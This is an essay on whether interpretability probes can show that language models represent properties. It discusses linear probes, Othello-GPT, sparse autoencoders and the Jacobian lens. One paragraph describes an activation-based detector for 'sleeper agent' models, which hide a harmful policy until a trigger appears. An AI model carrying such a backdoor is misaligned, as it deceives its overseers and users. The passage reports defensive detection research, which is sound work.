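# Whether interpretability probes can ground claims about a model's internal representations

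## What a probe does and what it is asked to prove

An interpretability probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of an input from a neural network's internal activity. The property might be the grammatical number of a noun, the position of a piece on a game board or the truth of a sentence. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) traces it to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) applied the same idea to image classifiers and called the small models "probes".

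Researchers have since reported that linear methods can apparently read many properties from the activity of large language models. *AdaptiveK* (2025), a paper on a neighbouring technique, mentions space and time, sentiment, political ideology, game states and truthfulness. Researchers usually describe such a result by saying that the network *represents* the property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, describe the standard procedure in vision research as training a linear probe and declaring a factor represented if accuracy is high. They argue that this test is too permissive. How permissive it is depends partly on what "represented" means, a question philosophers of mind asked about brains long before anyone asked it about language models.

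### Making a linear probe

A neural network turns an input into an output in a series of steps called layers. Roughly, each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. We can picture it as a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, often hundreds or thousands. Training a network adjusts its weights, but researchers who probe a network keep the weights fixed, or "frozen", and use the network only as a source of activations. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once without influencing what they measure.

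Suppose the question is whether a language model's activations carry the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. The work goes like this:

1. Collect inputs, say several thousand sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinet".
2. Label them: y = 1 if the subject is plural, y = 0 if it is singular.
3. Run each opening through the frozen network and record the activation h at one chosen layer and one chosen word.
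4. Fit the formula p(y = 1 | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b).
5. Test the result on openings that played no part in the fitting.

To compute w·h, you multiply each number in the activation by its own weight and add up the products. The number b shifts the total up or down, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), converts the total t into a probability between 0 and 1. If activations had only three numbers, and the probe had w = (1, 0, 1.5) and b = −1, then the activation (0.5, −1.2, 2) would give a total of 2.5 and a probability of about 0.92 that the subject is plural. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Alain and Bengio, who used the multi-class version of the formula, point out that this problem is convex, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

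A linear probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary and classifies everything on one side as plural. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary, which is why researchers speak of a "plural direction" or a "truth direction". A probe with hidden layers can learn a curved boundary.

The test in step 5 produces an accuracy, and an accuracy means little alone. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. If 85% of the test sentences have singular subjects, a program that always answers "singular" scores 85. Such a comparison figure is a baseline: the score that one can reach without the thing whose presence is in question. A more demanding baseline comes from an untrained network. Alain and Bengio inserted probes into a network for recognising handwritten digits before its training had begun, when its weights were still random, and the probes'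 error fell from 8% to 2% thanks to those random layers. A low error on a trained network, then, does not show that training put the information there or arranged it conveniently. (Control tasks, which give the probe random labels to learn, guard against a different problem, a probe that merely memorises.)

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle of a Toronto street map is the printed sheet, and the content is the layout of the streets. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding applies this distinction to language models. Harding treats the pattern of activations as a natural candidate for the vehicle and the information it carries about the input as the content, and says that only the vehicle interacts with the rest of the system.

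In a probing experiment, the fitted vector w picks out a candidate vehicle, which is how far an activation lies along one direction. The researcher supplies the candidate content, "the subject is plural", by labelling the data. The fitting procedure links the two only by correlation. If every plural subject in the sample had been a longer word than every singular one, the same w would have worked equally well as a probe for word length.

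### Four claims that a successful probe might support

People who say that a network "has", "encodes" or "represents" a property may mean quite different things. Belinkov complains that the literature uses words like "quality", "readability" and "usability" without precise definitions. For the example of grammatical number it helps to keep four claims apart:

1. **Decodable.** Some probe can predict from the activations, on new sentences, whether the subject is plural.
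2. **Easy to decode.** A very simple probe, such as a linear one, is enough.
3. **Used.** The state that the probe reads makes a difference to what the network does next, for instance to whether it continues with "is" or "are".
4. **Represented.** That state stands for the subject's being plural, and can therefore be right or wrong about it.

Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between decodability and ease of decoding with a picture of a lion beside a page of raw computer code. The code holds more information, but they remark that a human brain can process only the picture in time to save the person's life. Similarly, a network's layers cannot add information about the input image, but they can make it easier to decode. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the error of their linear probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they list. *A Survey on the Linear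 Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also distinguishes information being present from its being linearly decodable, and cites work in which a non-linear probe recovered the syntax of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes did. So the failure of a linear probe does not show that the information is missing. The four claims are also not strictly ordered, because a network could use information that no linear probe decodes well.

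A probe can find information in a network's activations without showing that the network uses it, because the probe's training doesn't involve the network's task. Researchers train the network on that task first, then train the probe on the activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability research, note that activations can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that nothing later in the network draws on. Testing whether the network uses the information requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations to see how the output changes. For example, one might shift the activation for "The keys to the cabinet" along w, towards the singular side, and check whether the network now prefers "is". There are several kinds of intervention, and each can go wrong in different ways.

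A system can use a state without using it as a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates this with a map of Toronto, which a person can use to navigate or to soak up spilled milk. The map plays a causal role in both cases, but it works *as a map* only in the first, because what it shows about the streets doesn't affect how well it absorbs milk. Yetman therefore proposes four conditions that together suffice for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature; the system can exploit that information; exploiting it enables behaviour towards the feature that holds up under small changes of circumstance; and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. If an intervention on the plural direction merely scrambled the network's output, it would show that the direction has a causal effect, but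 not that the network uses any information it carries about plurality.

Harding adds the possibility of misrepresentation. Suppose researchers further train BERT, a language model, to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One possible explanation is that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation may be false, but it makes sense only if some internal state can misrepresent a noun as a verb. Probe accuracy does not capture this, because a prediction that disagrees with the label lowers the score in the same way whether the probe misread the activation or the activation itself was mistaken.

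### Tree rings

A tree in a seasonal climate adds about one ring a year. Twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree was twelve years old when it died, in the same sense that smoke means fire; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses both examples. A linear probe with a weight of 1 and a bias of 0 can therefore decode the tree's age from its ring count. The wood in the rings helps hold the tree up, but no part of the tree uses the rings to tell its age. If the tree skips a ring in a bad summer, a forester who counts the rings will get its age wrong, but the tree itself has made no mistake. The rings therefore make the tree's age easy to decode without representing it, in the sense of representation that allows for error.

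Some philosophers would disagree. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition that explains representation as carrying information, and notes that probes make sense as evidence on such theories. If carrying information were all there is to representing, a successful probe would nearly settle whether a network represents something. But representation would then be very common. Yetman's map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, and hardly anyone wants to say that the map represents the ink supply. Machine learning researchers often do use the word this loosely, as Harding notes, when they call any intermediate activation a "representation". But then "the network represents truth" means little more than "a probe can predict truth from the activations", and it no longer helps explain why the network succeeds or fails.

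The weaker claims are enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the input sets off a hidden harmful policy. A single direction in the activations separated triggered from untriggered inputs, ranking a triggered input above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time. Such a detector must correlate reliably with the danger, but it can work whether or not the network represents anything.

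### Two senses of "ground"

Saying that a probe *grounds* a claim about a model's representations can mean either that the probe's result is evidence for the claim or that it makes the claim true. A thermometer reading of 39 °C is evidence that a patient has a fever, but the heat of the patient's body makes it true that the patient has a fever, whether or not anyone measures it.

Researchers offer probes as evidence that a network represents something, while theories of representation try to explain what makes such a claim true. A causal theory, in its simplest form, holds that a thought is about dogs because dogs cause thoughts of that kind. Other theories appeal to the function that a state has acquired, or to a structural correspondence between internal states and the world. These theories typically try to explain content without assuming content elsewhere. The *Stanford Encyclopedia*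 entry calls meaning "derived" when it depends on something like an agreement among people, as the percent sign's meaning does. If an activation meant "plural" only because a researcher had used that label, its content would also be derived, and the claim that the network represents number would be a claim about the researcher.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, observe that machine learning researchers usually work with the relation between an internal state and what the state stands for without an account of "what grounds it or fixes its content". They accept this as engineering practice but see a problem when people draw stronger conclusions, such as that models have captured the structure of reality.

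What counts as good evidence that a model represents something depends on what would make that claim true. If an internal state only has to carry information about the thing, a probe's accuracy on new inputs is close to the right measurement. If the network must also use that information, researchers have to intervene on the state and check whether the network's behavior changes. If what the state represents depends on how it acquired its function, part of the evidence lies in the network's training history, which a probe on a frozen network does not examine.

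Two challenges are more fundamental than the choice of measurement. The first is that researchers must already understand a property to probe for it, because they need to label which inputs have it before they can train the probe. The second, aimed at theories that activations represent the world by resembling it, is that a resemblance represents something only to an interpreter who takes it that way. If the interpreter does this using further representations, those need an interpreter too, and so on without end.

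## What a researcher must already know to train a probe

Before fitting a probe for grammatical number, a researcher must specify that property and label every training sentence for it. The researcher must also choose which layer of the network and which token position to read (a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model processes text), and a family of readout functions, such as all linear functions, from which the fitting picks one. A bad choice of layer or position can be enough to make the experiment fail. If a model processes text from left to right, the activation at the first word of "The keys to the cabinet" can't encode the subject's number, because the noun comes later.

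The labels usually take the most work, and they limit what researchers study. Belinkov points out that probing depends on existing annotated datasets, which are often limited to English and to certain properties. It also depends on researchers' guesses about which properties matter for the network's task, and those guesses can bias the conclusions.

### Subject matter, code and use

The objection that probing presupposes what it is meant to show can mean several things, depending on what the researcher allegedly had to know in advance.

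Researchers need to know the subject matter to label the inputs. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) treats this as a general problem for probing, because training a probe for a proposition requires the "ground truth" about whether the proposition holds in each training case. This is available for board games and miniature text worlds but much harder to get in realistic settings. Chalmers notes that probing suits belief-like states, where we can compare the activation with the facts, but does not obviously extend to goals, since we would first need independent information about the network's goals to label the training cases.

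A researcher can train a probe for plurality without knowing how the network encodes it. Fitting the probe reveals which of the several thousand numbers in an activation vary with plurality, and in what proportions. This is a real discovery about the network, although choosing the probe's function family already involves a guess about the encoding's form. A researcher who tries only linear probes is guessing that the encoding is linear.

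To claim that a network represents something, a researcher must also know how the network uses the code, which a probe alone does not show. Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of principle that philosophers use to decide what a state represents. Under information principles, the answer depends on what the state correlates with in the world, and under use principles, it depends on the processing and behaviour that the state drives. Many theories now combine the two. Probes rely on information, which Chalmers considers a general weakness of the method, though interventions partly address it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws on the philosophy of science to argue, similarly, that an internal structure helps to explain a system only once researchers have checked its role against effects on the system's output.

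### The circularity argument

Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier, because they also train classifiers on recorded activity. *Decoding the Brain*, a philosophical critique of that practice, calls the inference behind it the "decoder's dictum": if we can decode information from patterns of neural activity, then we have strong evidence about what those patterns represent.

In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, the neuroscientist Brette (2018) criticizes the wider habit of saying that neurons "encode" things. He argues, among other things, that a code carries information only by reference to things whose meaning is already known. His blog post *On the notion of information in neuroscience* illustrates this with Egyptian hieroglyphs. The Rosetta Stone, which carries the same text in Egyptian and Greek, makes a papyrus informative only to someone who can read Greek. Similarly,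 a labelled dataset makes a model's activations informative only to a researcher who already knows what labels such as "plural" mean.

Brette's main example is a neuron in the visual cortex whose firing rate varies with the tilt of a bar on a screen. The experimenter can infer the tilt from the rate by using a curve measured while only the tilt was changing. The animal has no such curve, and many other stimuli, including the same bar at a different contrast, could have produced the same rate. Brette therefore argues that saying "the neuron codes for orientation" adds nothing to the observation that its firing rate varies with orientation.

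Applied to probes, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To train a probe for a property, researchers must already be able to tell which inputs have it.
2. The trained probe is a mapping from activations to the researchers' labels.
3. Such a mapping is informative only to someone who already understands the labels.
4. The network has neither the labels nor the mapping.
5. So the probe's success shows what an activation can tell the researchers, and does not show that the activation stands for anything in the network.
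6. Anyone who concludes from the probe alone that the network represents the property has therefore assumed the content that they meant to establish.

Needing labels to train a probe does not make the method circular. An experimenter testing whether a dog can tell triangles from squares must know which cards show triangles, but that knowledge doesn't determine how the dog will do. The circularity argument does show that researchers cannot assume the network represents what their labels describe. A probe can be evidence for a claim about representation, but it cannot make the claim true.

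The premise that the network lacks the mapping is also weaker than it looks. A network's later layers do not need to *know* that a direction correlates with plurality in order to respond to it in a way that suits plural subjects. Training adjusts the early and late layers together, so the late ones can come to depend on whatever the early ones produce. Brette's own positive view leaves room for this. He thinks that a neuron's spikes are closer to actions on other neurons than to a picture left out for someone to inspect. In his reply to commentators, Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, he keeps the notion of representation and denies only that representations are encodings. (He also quotes two commentators who argue that encodings need an interpreter, which needs another interpreter, and so on. That regress is a separate objection.)

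Commentators in the same exchange proposed two ways to rescue the decoder's dictum. Some wanted to ask what the brain could decode, rather than what the experimenter could. Researchers who restrict themselves to linear probes often reason this way, since the next layer also begins by taking weighted sums. Brette answers that the brain doesn't turn its activity back into stimulus parameters. Similarly, no later layer of a language model has to produce the verdict "plural", and it only needs to make "are" more likely than "is". Other commentators proposed looking at whole populations of neurons instead of single ones. Brette replies that a vector, like a single number, needs someone who knows what it correlates with. The same argument applies to a probe on a 4,000-number activation.

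### What labels leave open

Labels determine what a probe is trained to predict, but they don't guarantee that it will succeed. A researcher can label every sentence in a set for plurality and still find that no probe in the chosen family predicts the labels on new sentences. The same kind of probe, trained with the same labels, can also succeed on one network and fail on another. Because the labels are the same in both cases, the difference must come from the networks.

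The reply is that probing only tests ways of sorting inputs that someone has already thought of. If a network sorts its inputs by a property that humans have no name for, no one will write the labels for it. Worse, a probe for a familiar property that overlaps with the unnamed one may score well, and the researcher will report the familiar property. Chalmers raises a related problem for "thought logging", his name for a running record of everything a system believes, wants and so on. Standard probing needs a separate probe for each proposition, so it can't produce a proposition that nobody anticipated. He discusses a partial improvement by Feng and colleagues (2024), who trained one probe for names, another for countries, and a third to tell which name goes with which country. Together, the probes can identify combinations such as "Greg lives in Italy", but someone still had to choose names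 and countries in advance.

A network trained on a board game has become the standard test of both the reply and the rejoinder.

### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Black and White take turns placing discs, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the mover's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network only to predict the next move in transcripts of such games. The transcripts listed the squares played, with no board, colours or rules. After training on about 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal about 0.01% of the time.

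To test whether the model's activations encoded the state of the board, the researchers then trained a probe for each square, with three possible labels: black, white or empty. Ground-truth labels were about as easy to get as they ever are, because a short program that follows the rules can compute the board from any transcript.

Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer got the contents of a square wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layers. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on a copy of the network with random weights. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20% on the trained network and about 27% on the random one.

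An error of 26% is about what a probe would get if it correctly identified which squares were occupied but assigned their colours at random, because slightly more than half of the 64 squares are occupied on average over a whole game. Occupancy is easy to work out. Discs never leave the board, so a square is occupied if it appears in the transcript or is one of the four that start out filled. The random network's score is therefore roughly what we would expect if its activations preserved the list of moves and little else. Colour is harder because one move can flip several discs, and the linear probes did little better than chance on it.

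Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network's representation of the board had seemed nonlinear because of the labels used to train the probes. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "theirs" for the opponent's discs. With these labels, linear probes got over 99% of squares right at the best layers.

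A little algebra shows why the change matters. For one occupied square, let m = +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t = +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour is the product c = m·t, with +1 for black. Suppose the activation carries m and t along two separate directions. A linear probe for colour computes a·m + b·t + k and classifies the disc as black when the total is positive. Classifying black discs correctly on Black's turn and on White's requires a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0, and adding these gives k > 0. Classifying white discs correctly on White's turn and on Black's requires a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0, which gives k < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, so it succeeds with either set of labels.

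When Nanda trained a linear colour probe only on positions where one player was about to move, it did well on those positions but got the colours systematically backwards on the other player's turns. This was a clue that the model represents discs as "mine" or "theirs", since a disc that stays black throughout the game switches between the two at every move.

### Editing the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues also changed the activations to test whether the network used the board state that the probe decoded. They picked a square, adjusted the activation until the nonlinear probe classified the square as holding a disc of the other colour, and let the network continue. If the network used this state, its predictions should now fit the altered board. They compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both illegal moves that were predicted and legal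 moves that were missed. The edit reduced the errors from about 2.7 per position to about 0.1.

They also edited boards into arrangements that no legal game can reach, and the results were just as good, even though the network can't have memorised what follows an impossible position. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later got similar results simply by adding or subtracting a multiple of the "mine" direction.

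Chalmers takes interventions of this kind as a stronger case that the network really has an attitude whose content is the state of the board. That seems right about use, because the edits provide evidence, which the probes couldn't, that later processing depends on this internal state in a way that suits the square's contents. But researchers still use the probe to choose where to edit, so they can only test properties for which someone has already written labels.

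*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models of different designs and found that they learned similar features of the board, so the original result was not a quirk of one network. However, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave an Othello-trained network a small amount of extra training to output the board, and its boards often contained mistakes. Yet a mistaken board could allow exactly the same next moves as the true one. They suggest that the network had learned enough about the board to work out the legal moves, but not necessarily the full board. A probe trained on plenty of labelled data might not reveal this, because it can find the full board whether or not the network tends to generalise in terms of it.

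Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, all of whom worked on the original Othello study, concede that the network also relies on a variety of brittle heuristics. They conclude that a world model may explain only part of what a network does. Their main contribution is a definition, which in simplified form says that a network contains a model of some aspect of the world if

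φ = g ∘ f ∘ α.

Here α turns the state of the world into input data (the game into a transcript), f turns the data into an activation, and g is a simple readout such as a linear probe. The function φ maps the world directly to the simplified description, for instance from the game to "the disc on e4 is mine". The equation requires applying α, f and g in turn to give the same answer as φ, at least approximately.

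The definition is empty unless φ and g both come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Otherwise we could take any readout, define φ as whatever it outputs, and find a "world model" in every network. It is harder to say what counts as simple for φ when the world is a person's mood than when it is a board game. Li and colleagues suggest functions that a human can understand, which in practice means judgments that human labellers can make, but they admit that this class is vague. So the researcher's prior understanding is part of the definition.

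They add that a world model counts as *learned* only if no comparably simple function could compute it directly from the input. By that standard, a model of which Othello squares are occupied would not count, since adding up the moves in the transcript gives the same information, but a model of the discs' colours plausibly would.

### Which side the relabelling supports

Defenders of the objection can point to Othello-GPT, the best-studied network in the field. For some months it appeared to have no linear code for its board, because researchers had labelled the discs as black or white. Its training gave it no reason to track colour as such. It needed to track which discs belonged to the player about to move and which to the opponent. No amount of extra data would have made the linear colour probe work, so someone had to think of using those labels instead.

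But the episode is hard to reconcile with the claim that labels determine the result. The colour labels were accurate and seemed natural to the people who chose them, yet the linear probe failed. The pattern in its failure pointed to the better labels, and the nonlinear probe, using the colour labels, had already shown that the information was present.

On balance, the relabelling supports the reply to the charge of circularity, but it doesn't answer the narrower complaint about untested schemes. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "black" into "mine" and back, which is why a slightly more flexible probe could make up for the wrong choice, and why it was feasible to find the right one. The complaint is strongest for a network whose categories have no such simple relation to ours. Researchers would then have no comparable hint, because the probes would do poorly or, more confusingly,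 moderately well.

### Networks whose code is known in advance

Researchers can check a method that looks for unknown structure by trying it where the structure is known. *Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The person who writes the program knows which variables the network computes, and the compiler fixes where in the activations each one goes, so researchers don't have to infer the encoding from a probe.

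A successful probe can mislead even when we know which variables a network holds. For example, a program can compute, at each position in a string, the fraction p of characters so far that are the letter x. The compiled network holds p in a known place. A linear probe trained to predict the fraction of characters that are *not* x will succeed perfectly, because that fraction is 1 − p, but the program has no such variable. The difference hardly matters in this case, but the probe would not have revealed which of the two the program computes.

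Compiled weights also look quite different from trained ones, so a method might pass on them and fail on real networks. InterpBench, a benchmark by Gupta and colleagues (2024), narrows this gap by using networks trained with gradient descent, the usual method. An added penalty pushed chosen parts of each network to act as chosen variables in a known algorithm, and the remaining parts to have no effect on the output. Gupta and colleagues used these networks mainly to grade methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task, rather than probes. MIB (2025), a larger benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, includes one of these networks and also tests how well methods can locate researcher-specified variables in ordinary language models. Methods trained with knowledge of the variable did best on that test, ahead of sparse autoencoders, which need no labels.

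These benchmarks can measure how often a method finds a variable that is there and how often it reports one that isn't. They provide little evidence about schemes no one has imagined, because in every case a person wrote down the variables beforehand.

### Calibrating thermometers

Early students of heat faced a similar problem with less prior knowledge. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes it in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To use a column of mercury as a thermometer, we need to know how its height depends on temperature. To find that out by experiment, we need to measure the temperature independently, which requires a thermometer. Brette's post gives a simpler version of the problem, in which a thermometer without markings carries as much information, in the engineer's sense, as one with a scale, but is nearly useless to someone who does not know how the level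 relates to temperature.

Investigators overcame this problem gradually. They began with the body's rough sense of hot and cold, which was enough to show that the liquid in a thermometer generally rose as things got warmer. They then looked for fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water, but even these varied until they controlled the conditions. Between the fixed points, thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed by several degrees, and nobody had a true reading to settle which was right. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass did not agree well enough at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed much better, so he preferred them.

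The history suggests that needing some prior grasp of a property doesn't make measuring it circular, as long as later results can correct the starting point. People eventually used the instruments to correct the bodily sense they had first relied on. The change from "black" to "mine" is a small correction of the same kind.

A researcher training a probe on Othello is better placed than Regnault was, because the rules of the game give the right label for every square. For a property like truth, the researcher's position is closer to Regnault's. Researchers can label easy sentences, such as those about capital cities, and use them as fixed points, but they want to apply the probe to sentences whose truth they don't know. They can run a version of Regnault's test by training several probes on different sets of easy sentences and checking whether the probes agree on the hard ones. If the probes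 disagree, at least some of them are wrong. Even if they agree, they might all be tracking something else that goes along with truth in easy cases, such as how widely people believe the sentence.

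## Reading activations without labels

If probes can find only properties that someone has labelled, one remedy is to stop using labels. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction that tracks truth using only pairs of contradictory statements, though researchers must choose truth as the property to look for. More ambitious methods don't require researchers to choose a property beforehand. They take in activations and return candidate features, lists of words or whole sentences. But someone still has to interpret the results, so these methods may only postpone the need for prior understanding.

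### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on recorded activations, without labels, to break each one into parts and then rebuild it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained several on activations from Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight language model, using 500 million tokens of web text. Each activation was a list of 2,304 numbers, and each autoencoder had 73,728 units, called latents, to describe it.

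The encoder turns an activation x into a list of latent values z, and the decoder turns z into an approximation x̂ of the original activation:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, b_enc and b_dec are constant shifts, and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Each latent has its own direction, which is a column of W_dec. The approximation x̂ is therefore a sum of directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent, plus the shift. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of

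‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the latent values and multiplies the total by λ, so every active latent costs something. Suppose x lies exactly along one latent's direction, at distance a from the origin, and the direction has length 1. Ignoring the shifts, the best value for that latent minimises (a − z)² + λz, which gives z = a − λ/2 if that is positive and zero otherwise. With λ = 0.5, a component of size 2 survives as 1.75, while one of size 0.2 disappears. The penalty thus leaves most latents at zero on any given input. (Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest values.)

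Researchers expect sparse autoencoders to work because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than its activations have dimensions by giving each feature a direction and using only a few at a time. Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder don't have to choose particular concepts in advance, but they do assume that the network's concepts are seldom active. That assumption may fit language better than other data. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that a concept like "serendipitous" rarely comes up in text, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in chess games.

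### Naming the features

Training yields numbered latents without names. To name latent 4,071, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and ask a language model to explain what activates it. They then score the explanation. In "detection" scoring, a language model reads the explanation and picks out the passages that should activate the latent. In "fuzzing", it uses the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage activate the latent. An older method, which takes more compute, has the language model use the explanation to predict the latent's value at each token, then correlates the predictions with the real values.

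Labeling the directions an autoencoder finds is roughly the reverse of probing, where the researcher chooses a label first and then fits a direction to it. In both cases, the score measures how well a human description agrees with a pattern of activity.

With sparse autoencoders, researchers find features first and name them afterwards, so they can discover features that nobody would have thought to look for. But a language model has to be able to put the name into words, and a feature that fits no familiar description will get either a low score or an approximate name. For example, if a latent responds to dogs only in sentences about danger, the explanation "dogs" might still score quite well. The method therefore still presupposes familiar concepts, though only at the naming step, where the presupposition is less restrictive but easier to overlook.

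### High scores from random networks

A good score for a feature's name also doesn't show that the network learned the feature. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including the input embeddings or leaving those as trained. As a control, they also ran the trained model on meaningless input, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

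Each autoencoder was trained on 100 million tokens of text. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then wrote and scored explanations for 100 latents sampled from each one. In the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained model, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores separate trained single-layer networks from random ones.

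The names for the random networks' features may have been accurate. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, much as the random digit recogniser in Alain and Bengio's experiment did about the digit. A latent that responds only to the word "bank" can therefore score very well in a network that has learned nothing. Consistent with this, Heap and colleagues found that latents from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth. The trained model's latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers, a difference from the random networks that the usual scores do not detect.

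Korznikov and colleagues later ran a related test, randomising parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. They froze either the encoder's or the decoder's directions at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their starting values. These constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 for the quality of their explanations, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on how well individual latents picked out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model's behaviour.

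These comparisons are a little less damaging than they sound. The mildest restriction required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which still lets it gain a component of 0.6 along any direction that training pushes it toward. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 lets a latent learn a great deal. In the stricter versions, training could still adjust the other half of the autoencoder.

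Korznikov and colleagues' test with known features is harder to dismiss. They made artificial activations by mixing 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, about 20 at a time, and gave the autoencoders the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. That best design recovered 99.9% when all the features were equally common, but real features probably aren't, and the features that the autoencoders missed were mostly rare. Autoencoders may therefore miss concepts that no one has thought of, because those may well be rare too.

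### The Jacobian lens

Researchers can also avoid labelling by taking the names from the network's own output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, identifies the words that an activation would make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text, on average across many contexts.

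A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final layer's activation changes when one number in an earlier layer's activation changes slightly. If h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token position t, the researchers compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. To read an activation h_ℓ, they then compute

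lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

W_U is the table the model itself uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The norm step rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which rank the whole vocabulary. Averaging over prompts matters because a direction may promote a word on a single prompt for reasons specific to that prompt.

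Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction associated with one token. Apart from the rescaling, the score for "spider" is the weighted sum v·h, where v is the "spider" direction. The lens is therefore a collection of linear probes, one for each token, whose weights come from the model's derivatives rather than from labeled sentences.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranked "spider" highly at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how far the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the model's top answer after such a swap matched the swapped-in concept in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in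 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. A broader test applied each swap to several kinds of question. For example, exchanging "France" for "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. The swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength.

They also compared the lens with ordinary probes for the unspoken step, which they built by averaging activations from prompts that implied it. They split each probe's direction into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part explained only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer to match in 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. So most of what a probe picks up may have little to do with how the model reaches its answer.

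However, a word's appearance in the readout doesn't show that it matters to the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared regardless of what the model had to do next. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answers to questions. For example, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens can also miss information that the model is using. To break lines at a consistent width, a model has to track their length, yet no numbers appeared in the readout until the researchers asked a question that required the count.

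### What the commentators accepted

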